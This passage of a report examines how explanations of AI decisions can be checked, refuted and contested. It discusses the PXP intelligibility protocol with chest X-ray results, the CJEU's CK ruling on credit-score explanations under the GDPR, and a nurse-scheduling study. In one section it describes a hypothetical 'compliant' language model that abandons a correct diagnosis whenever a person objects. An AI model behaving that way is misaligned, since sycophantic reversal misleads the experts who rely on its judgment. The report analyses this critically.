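- A *deductive* explanation also records how the statements connect.
- An *argumentative* explanation consists of arguments, together with a record of which ones support or attack which others.

They use "deductive" more loosely than this report does, because the connections need not guarantee the conclusion. In their example, daffodils are perennials and perennials live for at least two years, so a daffodil can live for *more* than two years. The conclusion is true but doesn't quite follow, because both premises would still hold if daffodils always died at exactly two years. They also call the step-by-step reasoning written by language models deductive.

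An argumentative explanation could give two arguments against the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House. One is that the country is a republic and has no king. The other is that the White House is the President's official residence, so it can't also be a king's. The two arguments support each other because they reach the same conclusion. A reader who disagrees can attack an argument by contradicting its conclusion or one of its premises.

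A system could have a language model write arguments for and against a claim, then use a fixed procedure such as Dung's to calculate the verdict. The arguments shown to the user would determine the verdict, so the explanation would be faithful to that part of the process. A user who added a successful counterargument would change the result and could see why. But the explanation would not show why the model wrote those arguments and left out others.

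Kotonya and Toni offer definitions and criteria but no experiment, so their paper can't show whether this format makes verdicts more accurate or helps readers find mistakes. Warren and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution, because its explanations didn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But those explanations were ordinary prose and didn't let readers change the verdict.

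### Acceptable is not the same as true

A formal verdict depends only on the arguments that somebody has entered and the attacks among them. The previous section gave an invented argument that vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source and therefore cause the climate crisis. If a language model wrote this argument and nobody entered an objection, Dung's procedure would accept it at once because it would have no attackers.

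A bad objection can do as much damage as a missing one. In the police example, the officer who added D might have misread the notice. The procedure would still reject C, accept B and let a fraudulent shop through, because an abstract framework cannot check whether an attack is sound. Adding arguments therefore makes the result more accurate only if people can detect and answer the bad ones.

One response is to grade the arguments. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord and colleagues combine ShadowProver, which searches for deductions, with ShadowAdjudicator, which compares inductive arguments of different strengths. They demonstrate the programs on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant chooses one of three doors. Behind one door is a million dollars, and behind each of the others is a donkey. The contestant picks Door 1,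 and the host, Monty, who knows where the money is, opens Door 3 to reveal a donkey. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to Door 2.

Most people say there is no reason to switch. Their argument is that two doors remain, so each has a 50 per cent chance of hiding the money. The argument for switching goes through the three places where the money could have been at the start:

- Behind Door 1, switching loses.
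- Behind Door 2, Monty has to open Door 3, so switching wins.
- Behind Door 3, Monty has to open Door 2, so switching wins.

These cases are equally likely, so switching wins two times out of three and staying wins one time out of three.

The two arguments have contradictory conclusions, so in Dung's framework each would attack the other and the grounded extension would be empty. Bringsjord and colleagues break the tie with an 11-point scale of likelihood. They reserve "certain" for mathematical beliefs. A belief based on perception can be at most "evident", because the senses can be wrong. The argument for switching gets this grade because it depends on what the contestant has seen of the game. The argument for staying includes no justification for its claim that the two remaining doors are equally likely. The best support they find for this claim is that many people say so, which makes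 it "more likely than not" at most, so the argument for switching wins.

This is the right result, but the grades don't show what the mistake is. Someone who favours staying could offer a better-sounding justification, such as that nothing we know distinguishes the two doors. The effective reply is that Monty had to avoid the money, so his choice of door gives us information. A contestant who hears this objection learns what is wrong with her argument, not just that it received a lower grade.

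The winning argument also assumes that Monty knows where the money is, which could be false. Suppose he opens Door 2 or Door 3 at random. In 600 games, the money is behind Door 1 in about 200, and Monty always reveals a donkey. In the other 400, he reveals the money in about 200 and a donkey in about 200. A donkey therefore appears in about 400 games, and staying and switching each win about 200 of them. A contestant who suspects that Monty is guessing is right to reject the argument for switching, whatever its grade.

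Bringsjord and colleagues expect that a person who receives the verified argument "will be enlightened". Their demonstration shows that the programs can find and rank the arguments, but it doesn't test whether anyone changes their mind. They note that many mathematicians aggressively insisted on staying. A person might follow all three cases and still feel that the two closed doors have even odds. She could test the argument with three playing cards and a friend who knows where the winning one is. In 30 rounds, she should expect to win about 20 times if she always switches and about 10 if she always stays.

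## A protocol for agreeing with, refuting and rejecting a model's explanation

A pathologist who corrected one of PEIRS's comments must have understood it well enough to find something wrong with it. Srinivasan and colleagues turned this observation into an axiom: if a person refutes a machine's explanation, then the explanation is *intelligible* (understandable) to that person. Refuting an explanation means, at a minimum, judging it incomplete or incorrect.

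Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the rule works because refuting an explanation seems to require understanding it, which is also why the rule looks circular. If refuting does require understanding, then a refutation is evidence of understanding, much as a good translation is evidence that the translator knows the language. But someone who doesn't refute an explanation may have understood it and agreed, or may not have understood it at all.

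### Thirty chest X-rays

Their main example comes from *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays* (Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020). Neural networks estimated the probability of signs that radiologists look for, such as an enlarged heart or *air-space opacification* (cloudy patches where the lungs should contain air). A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those probabilities, then produced the diagnosis. The system classified 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly but missed 7 of the 30 COVID cases.

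The path through the tree served as the explanation. For one image, the system answered "not COVID" because the probability of air-space opacification was low, the probability of an enlarged heart was high, and three other probabilities were low. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation didn't mention the opacification in the upper lobe of the right lung, which was consistent with COVID. The explanation was faithful to the tree's reasoning, but it didn't show how the networks had arrived at a low probability of opacification, which is where the mistake seems to have been.

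The radiologist assessed 30 images in this way:

| His view of the explanation | Thought the diagnosis right | Thought it wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

He refuted 13 explanations, so under the axiom those 13 were intelligible to him. We can't tell whether the other 17 were. He thought the diagnosis was right in all 17 cases, so he could have called the reasons sufficient after a quick glance, though he may equally have read them with care.

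The 13 refutations are not all equally good evidence either. A later paper by Baskar and colleagues reports that the radiologist clarified his objection in 11 cases but not in the other two. In those two, the word "incorrect" by itself doesn't show that he had followed the reasoning.

Khincha and colleagues asked the radiologist how useful each explanation was; they had not set out to measure understanding. He rated 17 of the written explanations useful, one somewhat useful and 12 not useful. He also rated a heat map useful for 14 images and a plain outline of the lungs useful for 21, although the outline contained no information about why the system had reached its diagnosis. Srinvasan and colleagues repeated the assessment with a second radiologist, who refuted different explanations, so a result for one expert may not hold for another.

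### Four possible replies

Baskar, together with Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, developed the idea into a communication protocol called PXP, for "predict and explain". Baskar and colleagues published it in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025. A session concerns one case, such as an X-ray, and either side may be a person or a machine:

1. One side sends its prediction and an explanation.
2. The other side compares both with its own.
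3. If both agree, it replies *ratify*. If neither agrees, it replies *reject*.
4. If only one agrees, it tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and explanation both agree with the ones it received, it replies *revise*. Otherwise it replies *refute*.

Each reply includes the sender's current prediction and explanation, so the other side can respond in the same way. Either side can end the session, and one version of the protocol limits how often the two can repeat the same reply.

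Suppose that the system sends "not COVID, because there are no cloudy patches", a shortened form of the real explanation. The radiologist's reply depends on his own view of the image (these views are invented, apart from the last, which resembles his real objection):

| The radiologist's view | Same diagnosis? | Same reason? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not COVID, because the lungs are clear | Yes | Yes | Ratify |
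| Not COVID, because a cloudy patch looks like tuberculosis; on a second look, he decides that there is no patch | Yes | Not at first | Revise |
| Not COVID, because a cloudy patch looks like tuberculosis; on a second look, he still sees it | Yes | No | Refute |
| No cloudy patches, but he still suspects early COVID | No | Yes | Refute |
| COVID, because of a cloudy patch | No | No | Reject |

If the human refutes the explanation by pointing to signs of tuberculosis, a system that can learn may adopt that reason and reply *revise*. The human then ratifies the new explanation and the session ends. If the system can't reach agreement, it refutes the human's explanation in turn. But after a rejection, the only possible replies are another rejection or the end of the session, if both sides use the same standard for agreement.

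Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility by the replies:

- A session is *one-way intelligible* for the human if the human sends at least one *ratify* or *revise* and never sends *reject*. The definition for the machine is the same.
- A session is *two-way intelligible* if it is one-way intelligible for both sides.
- A system is *strongly intelligible* for a human if every session between them is one-way intelligible for the human.
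- A system is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if, in addition, the human sends *revise* at least once.

The last two names come from Michie. He required an ultra-strong system to teach people to perform better, whereas here the person only has to change their mind.

### The same answers, counted the other way

Baskar and colleagues applied these definitions to the same 30 X-rays. They tagged the radiologist's answers as 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections, and counted only the ratifications as one-way intelligible. The radiologist's answers were the same in the first paper, but there the other 13 explanations, classed as refuted, counted as intelligible, and the 17, classed as sufficient, supported no conclusion.

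A refutation is unreliable evidence that a person understood an explanation. Baskar and colleagues imagine a "lucky machine" that makes the right prediction by chance and gives a gibberish explanation. A person could call that explanation incorrect and supply a proper one without having understood a word the machine gave. They concede that nobody can tell from the tag *refute* whether a person understood a proof and disagreed with a step, or couldn't follow it. Under the first axiom, both would count as understanding, so a session that contains only refutations no longer qualifies.

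Strictly speaking, the two papers don't contradict each other. The second has six axioms, each giving a sufficient sign of intelligibility. It keeps refutation as one of them and adds ratification as another. It proves that, under certain assumptions, at least one axiom applies whenever the protocol classes a session as intelligible. It doesn't prove the reverse, so a session can fail the protocol's definition even though the person understood everything.

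But a ratification is no better evidence of understanding than a refutation, and is probably worse evidence than a refutation with a stated reason. John Jones's physician understood the explanation for prescribing penicillin and disagreed with both the recommendation and the reasoning. Under the protocol she would reply *reject*, and the session would not be intelligible for her. Her colleague who prescribes whatever appears on the screen could reply *ratify* every time, and the system would be strongly intelligible for him. At least in cases like these, the definition wrongly treats agreement as understanding.

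The X-ray example shows the problem. In five cases the radiologist thought the diagnosis was wrong and the explanation was incomplete or incorrect, so neither matched his view. All five should be rejections under the protocol's rule, but Baskar and colleagues tagged three as refutations because he had called the explanation incomplete. His remark about the upper lobe, which may well come from one of those three cases, is the best evidence in the exercise that he had read and understood an explanation.

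A revision is ambiguous too. The proof about the axioms assumes that a person who changes their view to match the machine's has improved, which is true only if the machine was right. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, many people switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion. If they also endorsed the reasons, the protocol would record each switch as a *revise*, the reply that ultra-strong intelligibility requires.

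Baskar and colleagues use a more demanding test when the information goes from people to machines than they do for the radiologist, who only had to agree. In one of their examples, researchers gave chemists' knowledge about the structure of molecules to two types of neural network. The knowledge counted as intelligible to a network only where it improved the network's predictions, which it did on 71 of 73 datasets for one type and 63 for the other.

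### Who persuaded whom?

In *Multi-turn human–LLM interaction through the lens of a two-way intelligibility protocol*, Mestha, Bania and colleagues examined how a human expert and a language model can analyse data together using natural language. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a scheduling program calls on each side in turn, and the two communicate only through messages in a shared database. The protocol is meant to capture and measure how far the two sides understand each other.

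The replies alone can't measure whether a person understands the explanations. Either side of a session may be a machine, so two programs that exchange the right replies would have a two-way intelligible session even if no person could follow their explanations.

A high share of two-way sessions also wouldn't show who had persuaded whom. A two-way session needs at least one *ratify* or *revise* from the human and no *reject*. If the human ratifies and never revises, the model may have agreed with the human from the start or changed its position during the session.

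Baskar and colleagues describe a "compliant machine" that revises its view to suit the person, and they class its sessions as two-way intelligible. A language model that abandoned a correct diagnosis whenever someone objected would get the same classification. Their "obdurate machine" never revises its view. If the person keeps refuting it, the session counts as intelligible for neither side, even though two specialists can understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

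Sometimes the record doesn't show whether the person agreed. Baskar and colleagues examined two sessions with ACUITY, a program that helps security experts find cyberattacks. The expert objected to the program's explanations, the program changed them, and the expert ended each session by choosing "none". That choice could mean the expert was satisfied or had given up. The sessions are two-way intelligible only if the expert was satisfied.

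### Measuring what a person can do afterwards

Michie's original criterion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the person says about the explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends testing whether people can correctly use what a machine tells them. Srinvasan and colleagues had also included improved human performance among their axioms, but warned that the improvement must come from the explanation.

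A comparison group makes this possible. Let $\tau_{ex}$ be the average score on new problems of people who studied a machine's explanations, and $\tau_h$ the average score of similar people who learned from examples alone. The effect of the explanations is

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used this measure to find out whether explanations could teach people how to look for a fault in an electrical circuit. The best first test rules out about half of the possible faults. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four always leaves four, while a test of a single fault usually leaves seven. A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models then explained the rules in English. Other language models helped grade the explanations and scored them above ones made from hand-written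 templates.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. One group learned from examples with feedback, another also read the language models' explanations, and a third read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. In a later exploratory analysis, the experts' explanations helped people who had done well on their first problem, but the language models' explanations did not. High ratings from the language models did not predict whether people would learn.

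This measure is also limited, because it can't detect that someone has understood a *bad* explanation. A person who understands a poor strategy, and therefore ignores it, may score no better than someone who never read about it. To test whether people understand a faulty explanation, researchers could ask them to predict what the system will do next or to say which step is wrong.

Whether a person should *accept* the machine's claim is a separate question. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a protocol in which agreement doesn't count. A language model defends a claim, and a person asks for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first. Questions that only clarify the argument don't count as evidence.

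For example, an organiser might check a randomly chosen entry in a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. More checks catch more false claims, but they give the person more chances to wrongly reject a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time and a person wrongly fails a true claim in 2 per cent of checks. Five checks would let through about 3 per cent of false claims and 90 per cent of true ones. Ten would let through about 0.1 per cent of false claims and 82 per cent of true ones.

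Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error if someone can supply such rates for the task, which is easier for schedules than for X-rays. Their simulations used a second language model as the checker, so they don't show how reliably people would check.

### Withholding an explanation before anyone sees it

In all these protocols, a person has to deal with bad explanations. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose filtering them out first. Their program, REX, scores each explanation, and if the score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction and leaves the decision to a person. REX learns from people's ratings and from automatic estimates of faithfulness and *stability*, which is low if the same prediction can receive conflicting explanations.

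The researchers tested REX on a model that predicts whether a football shot will result in a goal. Each explanation used arrows to show how features such as distance to the goal raised or lowered the probability. They recruited 175 people, kept the answers of 149 and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. An explanation counted as poor if its average rating was below 3 out of 5.

Given one good and one poor explanation chosen at random, REX scored the good one higher 64 per cent of the time, so it would make many mistakes. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the four alternatives were right 39 to 53 per cent of the time. One alternative, which used the model's confidence in its prediction, was right 46 per cent of the time, so confidence did not predict whether people would like the explanation.

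The ratings have the same problem as PXP, because people were asked how much they agreed with the explanation. If the model relies on an irrelevant feature and its explanation faithfully shows this, people will probably rate the explanation low, and REX will learn to withhold similar ones. This protects users from a dubious prediction, but it also hides evidence that could help someone correct the model. REX may also show a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction.

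For the 30 X-rays, a perfect filter for the first radiologist would withhold the 13 explanations that he refuted. Five of them came with diagnoses he thought wrong, four with diagnoses he was unsure about and four with diagnoses he thought right. He would see only the 17 cases in which he agreed with everything, and he would never write his remark about the upper lobe. Srinvasan and colleagues recommend the opposite approach, "Refute, Revise, Repeat", which uses such remarks to improve the system.

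The same filter would also work poorly for the second radiologist, who refuted different explanations. We can't tell from Stradiotti and colleagues' result how serious this problem is, because they removed the explanations their raters disagreed about most.

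## A refused phone contract: the European right to an intelligible explanation

The radiologists who assessed the explanations of X-rays were experts, and the researchers wanted to hear their objections. Customers rejected after an automated credit check seldom know anything about credit scoring, and the company may not want to hear their objections. EU law gives these customers the right to an explanation and the right to contest the decision. In a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court decided what such an explanation must contain.

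### Ten euros a month

*CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone company refused to conclude or extend a contract with her because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's credit, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm appealed, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and mentioned that it had "aggregated" some of her sociodemographic data "in an equivalent manner". On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the firm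 had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the firm had already done enough, so she took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

That court noticed that the firm's information seemed to be false. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK indicated that she was very creditworthy, yet the phone company had turned her down for the opposite reason. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm had to disclose at least:

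- the personal data it had used as factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the firm would also have to list the scores the same formula produced for other people in the six months before and after hers.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this was required by EU law. It also asked whether the information had to be good enough for CK to verify its accuracy and contest the decision effectively, and what should happen if the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

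### What an explanation must contain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person may express her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 separately entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

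Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. The CJEU held that Article 15 does create one, mainly because people who cannot understand why a system decided against them cannot fully use their right to contest the decision.

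The Court then had to interpret "meaningful", because the GDPR's official language versions differ and are all equally authoritative. The French and Dutch versions require useful information and the Romanian version requires relevant information, while the English and German words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its quality. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible. It found "logic" similarly broad, since the Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish version uses a word for "principles".

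According to the English version of the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The description must also be concise and easy to access, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex.

A complex formula alone fails this test, as does a detailed description of every step, because the Court considered neither concise and intelligible enough. Thompson's chess table had the same defect. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might instead accept a *counterfactual*, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The judgment leaves some doubt about whether counterfactuals would be enough without any description of the procedure.

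The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet did produce a second, unfavourable profile of CK for the phone company, she is entitled to see it, and the firm must explain why it differs from the score it sent her. But the test does not require the principles to be sound. A firm that lowers the score of everyone who has recently moved house can satisfy it by saying so plainly, even if moving house is unrelated to paying bills.

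### Two replies to the same customer

Suppose that a simple scoring program has turned down a 29-year-old customer. This reply would plausibly meet the standard:

> You scored 51 out of 100, and the phone company requires 60. We added up points for three facts about you and used no other information. You received 25 of 50 points for your **payment record**, which shows an unpaid bill of €85 from a furniture shop, dated March 2025. Without that bill, you would have received 50 points and scored 76. You received 14 of 30 points for **time at your address**, where you have lived for five months. After two years, you would have received 24 points and scored 61. You received 12 of 20 points for your **age**, and no other age would have raised your score to 60.

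This one would not:

> We assessed your creditworthiness with a recognised statistical method that combines payment data with sociodemographic data, which we aggregated in an equivalent manner. Your result was below the level required for this product.

The second reply is readable, but the customer can't tell from it which facts counted against her. The first identifies the data and shows how each item affected the score and what would have changed the outcome. It also fits the advice a data protection lawyer gave companies after an adviser to the Court published an opinion on the case. The lawyer told them to disclose the method, the criteria and their weighting, but not necessarily a formula, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

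If the program had used a formula such as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}}$$

then sending the customer this line with the correct numbers would also have failed, although an expert could have used it to reproduce her score exactly. Real scoring systems may use far more than three facts, and their effects may not simply add up, which makes a reply as short as the first one harder to write without leaving something out.

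### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet originally argued that it had a trade secret to protect. The CJEU accepted that such interests count, but it did not let the company decide the matter itself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever this would compromise a trade secret.

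The expert's list of other people's scores might therefore go to a judge, who could release all, some or none of it to CK. If CK sees none of it, she can't check for herself that the explanation is faithful and has to rely on the judge's check. A mathematician may similarly rely on Lean to check a proof, but a judge may miss a faulty step that Lean's kernel would reject.

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since the ruling CK was trying to enforce. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) sent a circular about it to the trade association for financial service providers, to make firms aware of people's right to information about credit scoring.

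### When a score counts as a decision

An earlier case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA had largely ruled out another defence Dun & Bradstreet might have tried, that it had only produced a score and the phone company had refused the contract. The CJEU had suspended CK's case to wait for the result of the SCHUFA case.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. This was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, an agency that automatically calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan is making a decision if lenders rely heavily on the result. The agency then has to comply with Article 22 itself.

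Otherwise, a customer could have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, the agency would not have had to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have the information.

Whether the ruling applies still depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. If an employee weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it, Article 22 may not apply, and the customer may lose both the explanation and the right to contest the decision. Article 22 should still apply if the employee simply follows the score, but the customer will find it hard to tell whether that happened.

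### Which rights apply in December 2026

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

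| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others rely heavily | Those based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person takes them |
| Who must explain | The firm responsible for processing the data | The organisation that used the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
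| Right to contest | Yes, in Article 22 | None in this article |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Formally applicable, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 |

The GDPR column may change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU governments agreed their position on a package of GDPR amendments on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and the two will then negotiate. For now, the existing text applies.

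The status of Article 86 is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems just before they were due to take effect, but left Article 86 unchanged. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. People therefore appear to have had this right since August.

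But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, among others. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk and gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the rules. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today and applies to the whole Act except the banned practices. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

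A court could still decide that the legislators meant Article 86 to apply at once, since they postponed other provisions by name but not this one. For now, though, a customer refused a phone contract would do better to rely on the GDPR.

### Does an explanation give her grounds for a challenge?

The reasons given for a legal decision help the person affected decide whether to challenge it and help a higher court review it, but these two functions can conflict. A handbook from LAG, a British legal publisher, warns that a tribunal's reasons can turn into a letter to the appeal tribunal that most claimants would struggle to understand. The Vienna expert's list has the same problem, because it would suit another expert much better than CK. The CJEU's solution is in effect two explanations, a plain one for the customer and, if necessary, a more detailed one for the authority or court.

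Experts disagree about whether technical explanation tools can produce a plain explanation. The argument that they can is that a program can find counterfactuals by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the scoring system. This works even if nobody can read the system's formula, and the firm does not have to publish it. Tools such as LIME, which supplied explanations in the experiment with online reviews, work in a similar way.

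One objection is that such a tool describes how the output varies, which may not be the same as the procedure that the firm "actually applied". LIME's results are also estimates, so they can be wrong about what mattered. A more serious problem is that a perfectly faithful answer may not help the customer to argue that the decision was wrong. The first invented reply is about as clear as a customer could hope for, but it supports only some of the objections she might have:

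| Her objection | What she needs to know | Does the reply tell her? |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture bill isn't hers | That the bill is on record and lowered her score | Yes |
| The firm should not use her age | That age counts, and how much | Yes, but not why the firm uses it |
| Moving house says little about whether people pay | How often recent movers fail to pay | No |
| The program disadvantages some group of people | The scores of many other customers | No |
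| The firm used a different procedure | The system itself, or an inspector's report on it | No |

Like MYCIN's rule traces, the reply lacks what Toulmin called backing. A physician might supply it from her own knowledge of medicine, but a phone customer can't be expected to know how often people who moved five months ago fail to pay their bills.

The opposite danger is an explanation that satisfies her when it should not. Suppose that the furniture bill belongs to the previous tenant of her flat, and that the firm writes this instead:

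> We want every customer to be comfortable with their monthly payments. Moving house is expensive, and people often need time to recover financially. Once you have lived at your address for two years, you will qualify.

This advice is correct if nothing else changes, because her score would then be 61. It is also kinder and easier to read than the list of points. But if the customer believes it, she will wait 19 months when she could have had the bill removed at once. She might well believe it, since written explanations swayed many of the participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

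A firm can do this without lying. If it holds 20 facts about a customer, it could suggest a change to any one of them or to any of 190 pairs, and somebody has to choose which changes to mention. The friendly letter would breach the CJEU's standard because it omits the firm's use of her payment record. She can't detect that omission by reading the letter, but she could discover it by requesting a copy of her data, a separate right under Article 15, and finding a furniture bill she doesn't recognise.

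The best reply to critics of explanation tools is therefore that the law does not rely on the explanation alone. The customer can use her data to check the facts, the authority can inspect the system, and a human can reconsider the result. This is a fair defence of the law as a whole, but anyone who makes it must accept that the third and fourth objections in the table need evidence about other people, which no explanation of a single customer's score can provide.

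She can still make one kind of objection without knowing how the system works. A credit score is an inductive argument that most people with records like hers are too likely not to pay, and she can refute it as John Jones's physician did, by adding a missing fact. For example, she could offer to pay for the first year in advance, which at €10 a month would cost her €120. The sentence "We used no other information" helps her, because it means the program can't have taken such an offer into account. But her offer will achieve nothing if the employee who reads it has no authority to overrule the score. Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems have this authority.

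## Nurse scheduling and the power to overrule advice at work

Many people who use AI systems at work, like the employee who reads a customer's objection to a credit score, receive a recommendation about somebody else and are supposed to check it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked hospital staff to approve or decline an AI system's suggestions for changing a ward's shift plan.

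### Six suggestions, with and without reasons

Sixteen people from one hospital took part. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses who work the shifts. They used a prototype containing a shift plan for 22 nurses that was adapted from a real ward's. The program forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. It then looked for single changes that would bring the plan closer to the forecasts and the working-time rules, such as giving a nurse the day off when an early shift had too many staff.

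Each participant used two versions, in an order that varied from person to person. Both versions listed six suggestions and highlighted the affected shifts in the plan. One also gave a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

| Average per participant | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
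| Suggestions approved, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share on the list of broken rules | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| Share on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |

Participants approved 71 of 96 suggestions without explanations and 72 of 96 with them. Neither approvals nor confidence differed significantly between the versions, but the shift in attention from the plan to the suggestions was significant.

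People still liked the explanations. Eleven found them useful, and five said reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. One preferred the version without them because "Less is more," and three didn't notice the explanations.

Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the explanations as reassurance and so looked less at the plan to check whether the suggestions made sense. This is plausible, but the eye-tracking is weaker evidence than it seems. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, so giving people more text to read next to the suggestions automatically lowers the plan's share. The average time spent on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times.

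The study also can't show whether less checking did harm, because the researchers didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong. They counted approvals, which measure compliance rather than acceptance. With only 16 participants, they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Facts that only the planner has

The explanations were probably faithful. The program gave each possible plan a penalty for bad staffing and broken rules, and it took each explanation from the part of the penalty that the change reduced most. But "reduction of overstaffing" is barely an argument. It gives a goal without giving how many nurses the shift needs or has, so a planner has to go back to the forecast and the plan to check it.

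She may also know something that isn't in either. One participant pointed out that colleagues have many wishes about their shifts, so a human should look at the plan again. Suppose the program suggests a day off for a nurse who has asked for extra shifts that month. The planner can agree that the shift has one person too many and still decline, because somebody else would rather have the day off. This is the same kind of refutation as the laboratory report on John Jones's resistant strain. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend that future versions take staff preferences into account from the start and let planners explain why they decline a suggestion.

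Participants who felt more confident in their decisions approved fewer suggestions. They may have been better at spotting unsuitable ones, or just surer of themselves.

Another part of the study tested whether people understood how uncertain the forecasts were. The program drew a shaded band around each forecast, and a wider band meant more uncertainty. Many participants picked the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even when a note explained how to read it. Average confidence fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the bands to 3.94 with them. Lower confidence can be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but not if it comes from misreading the chart. Participants also wondered what to do with the information. One suggested planning a reserve of staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

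### What a good refusal is worth

A simple calculation shows what the power to refuse can add. Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the approved outputs 90 per cent right. Another reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
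| Rejected | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Approved | 855 | 40 | 895 |

Now 855 of the 895 approved outputs are correct, or about 95.5 per cent, but she has also rejected 45 correct outputs. If she had rejected 105 outputs at random, about 90 per cent of the rest would still be correct, so the improvement comes entirely from her ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. That ability would make no difference if her employer ignored her rejections.

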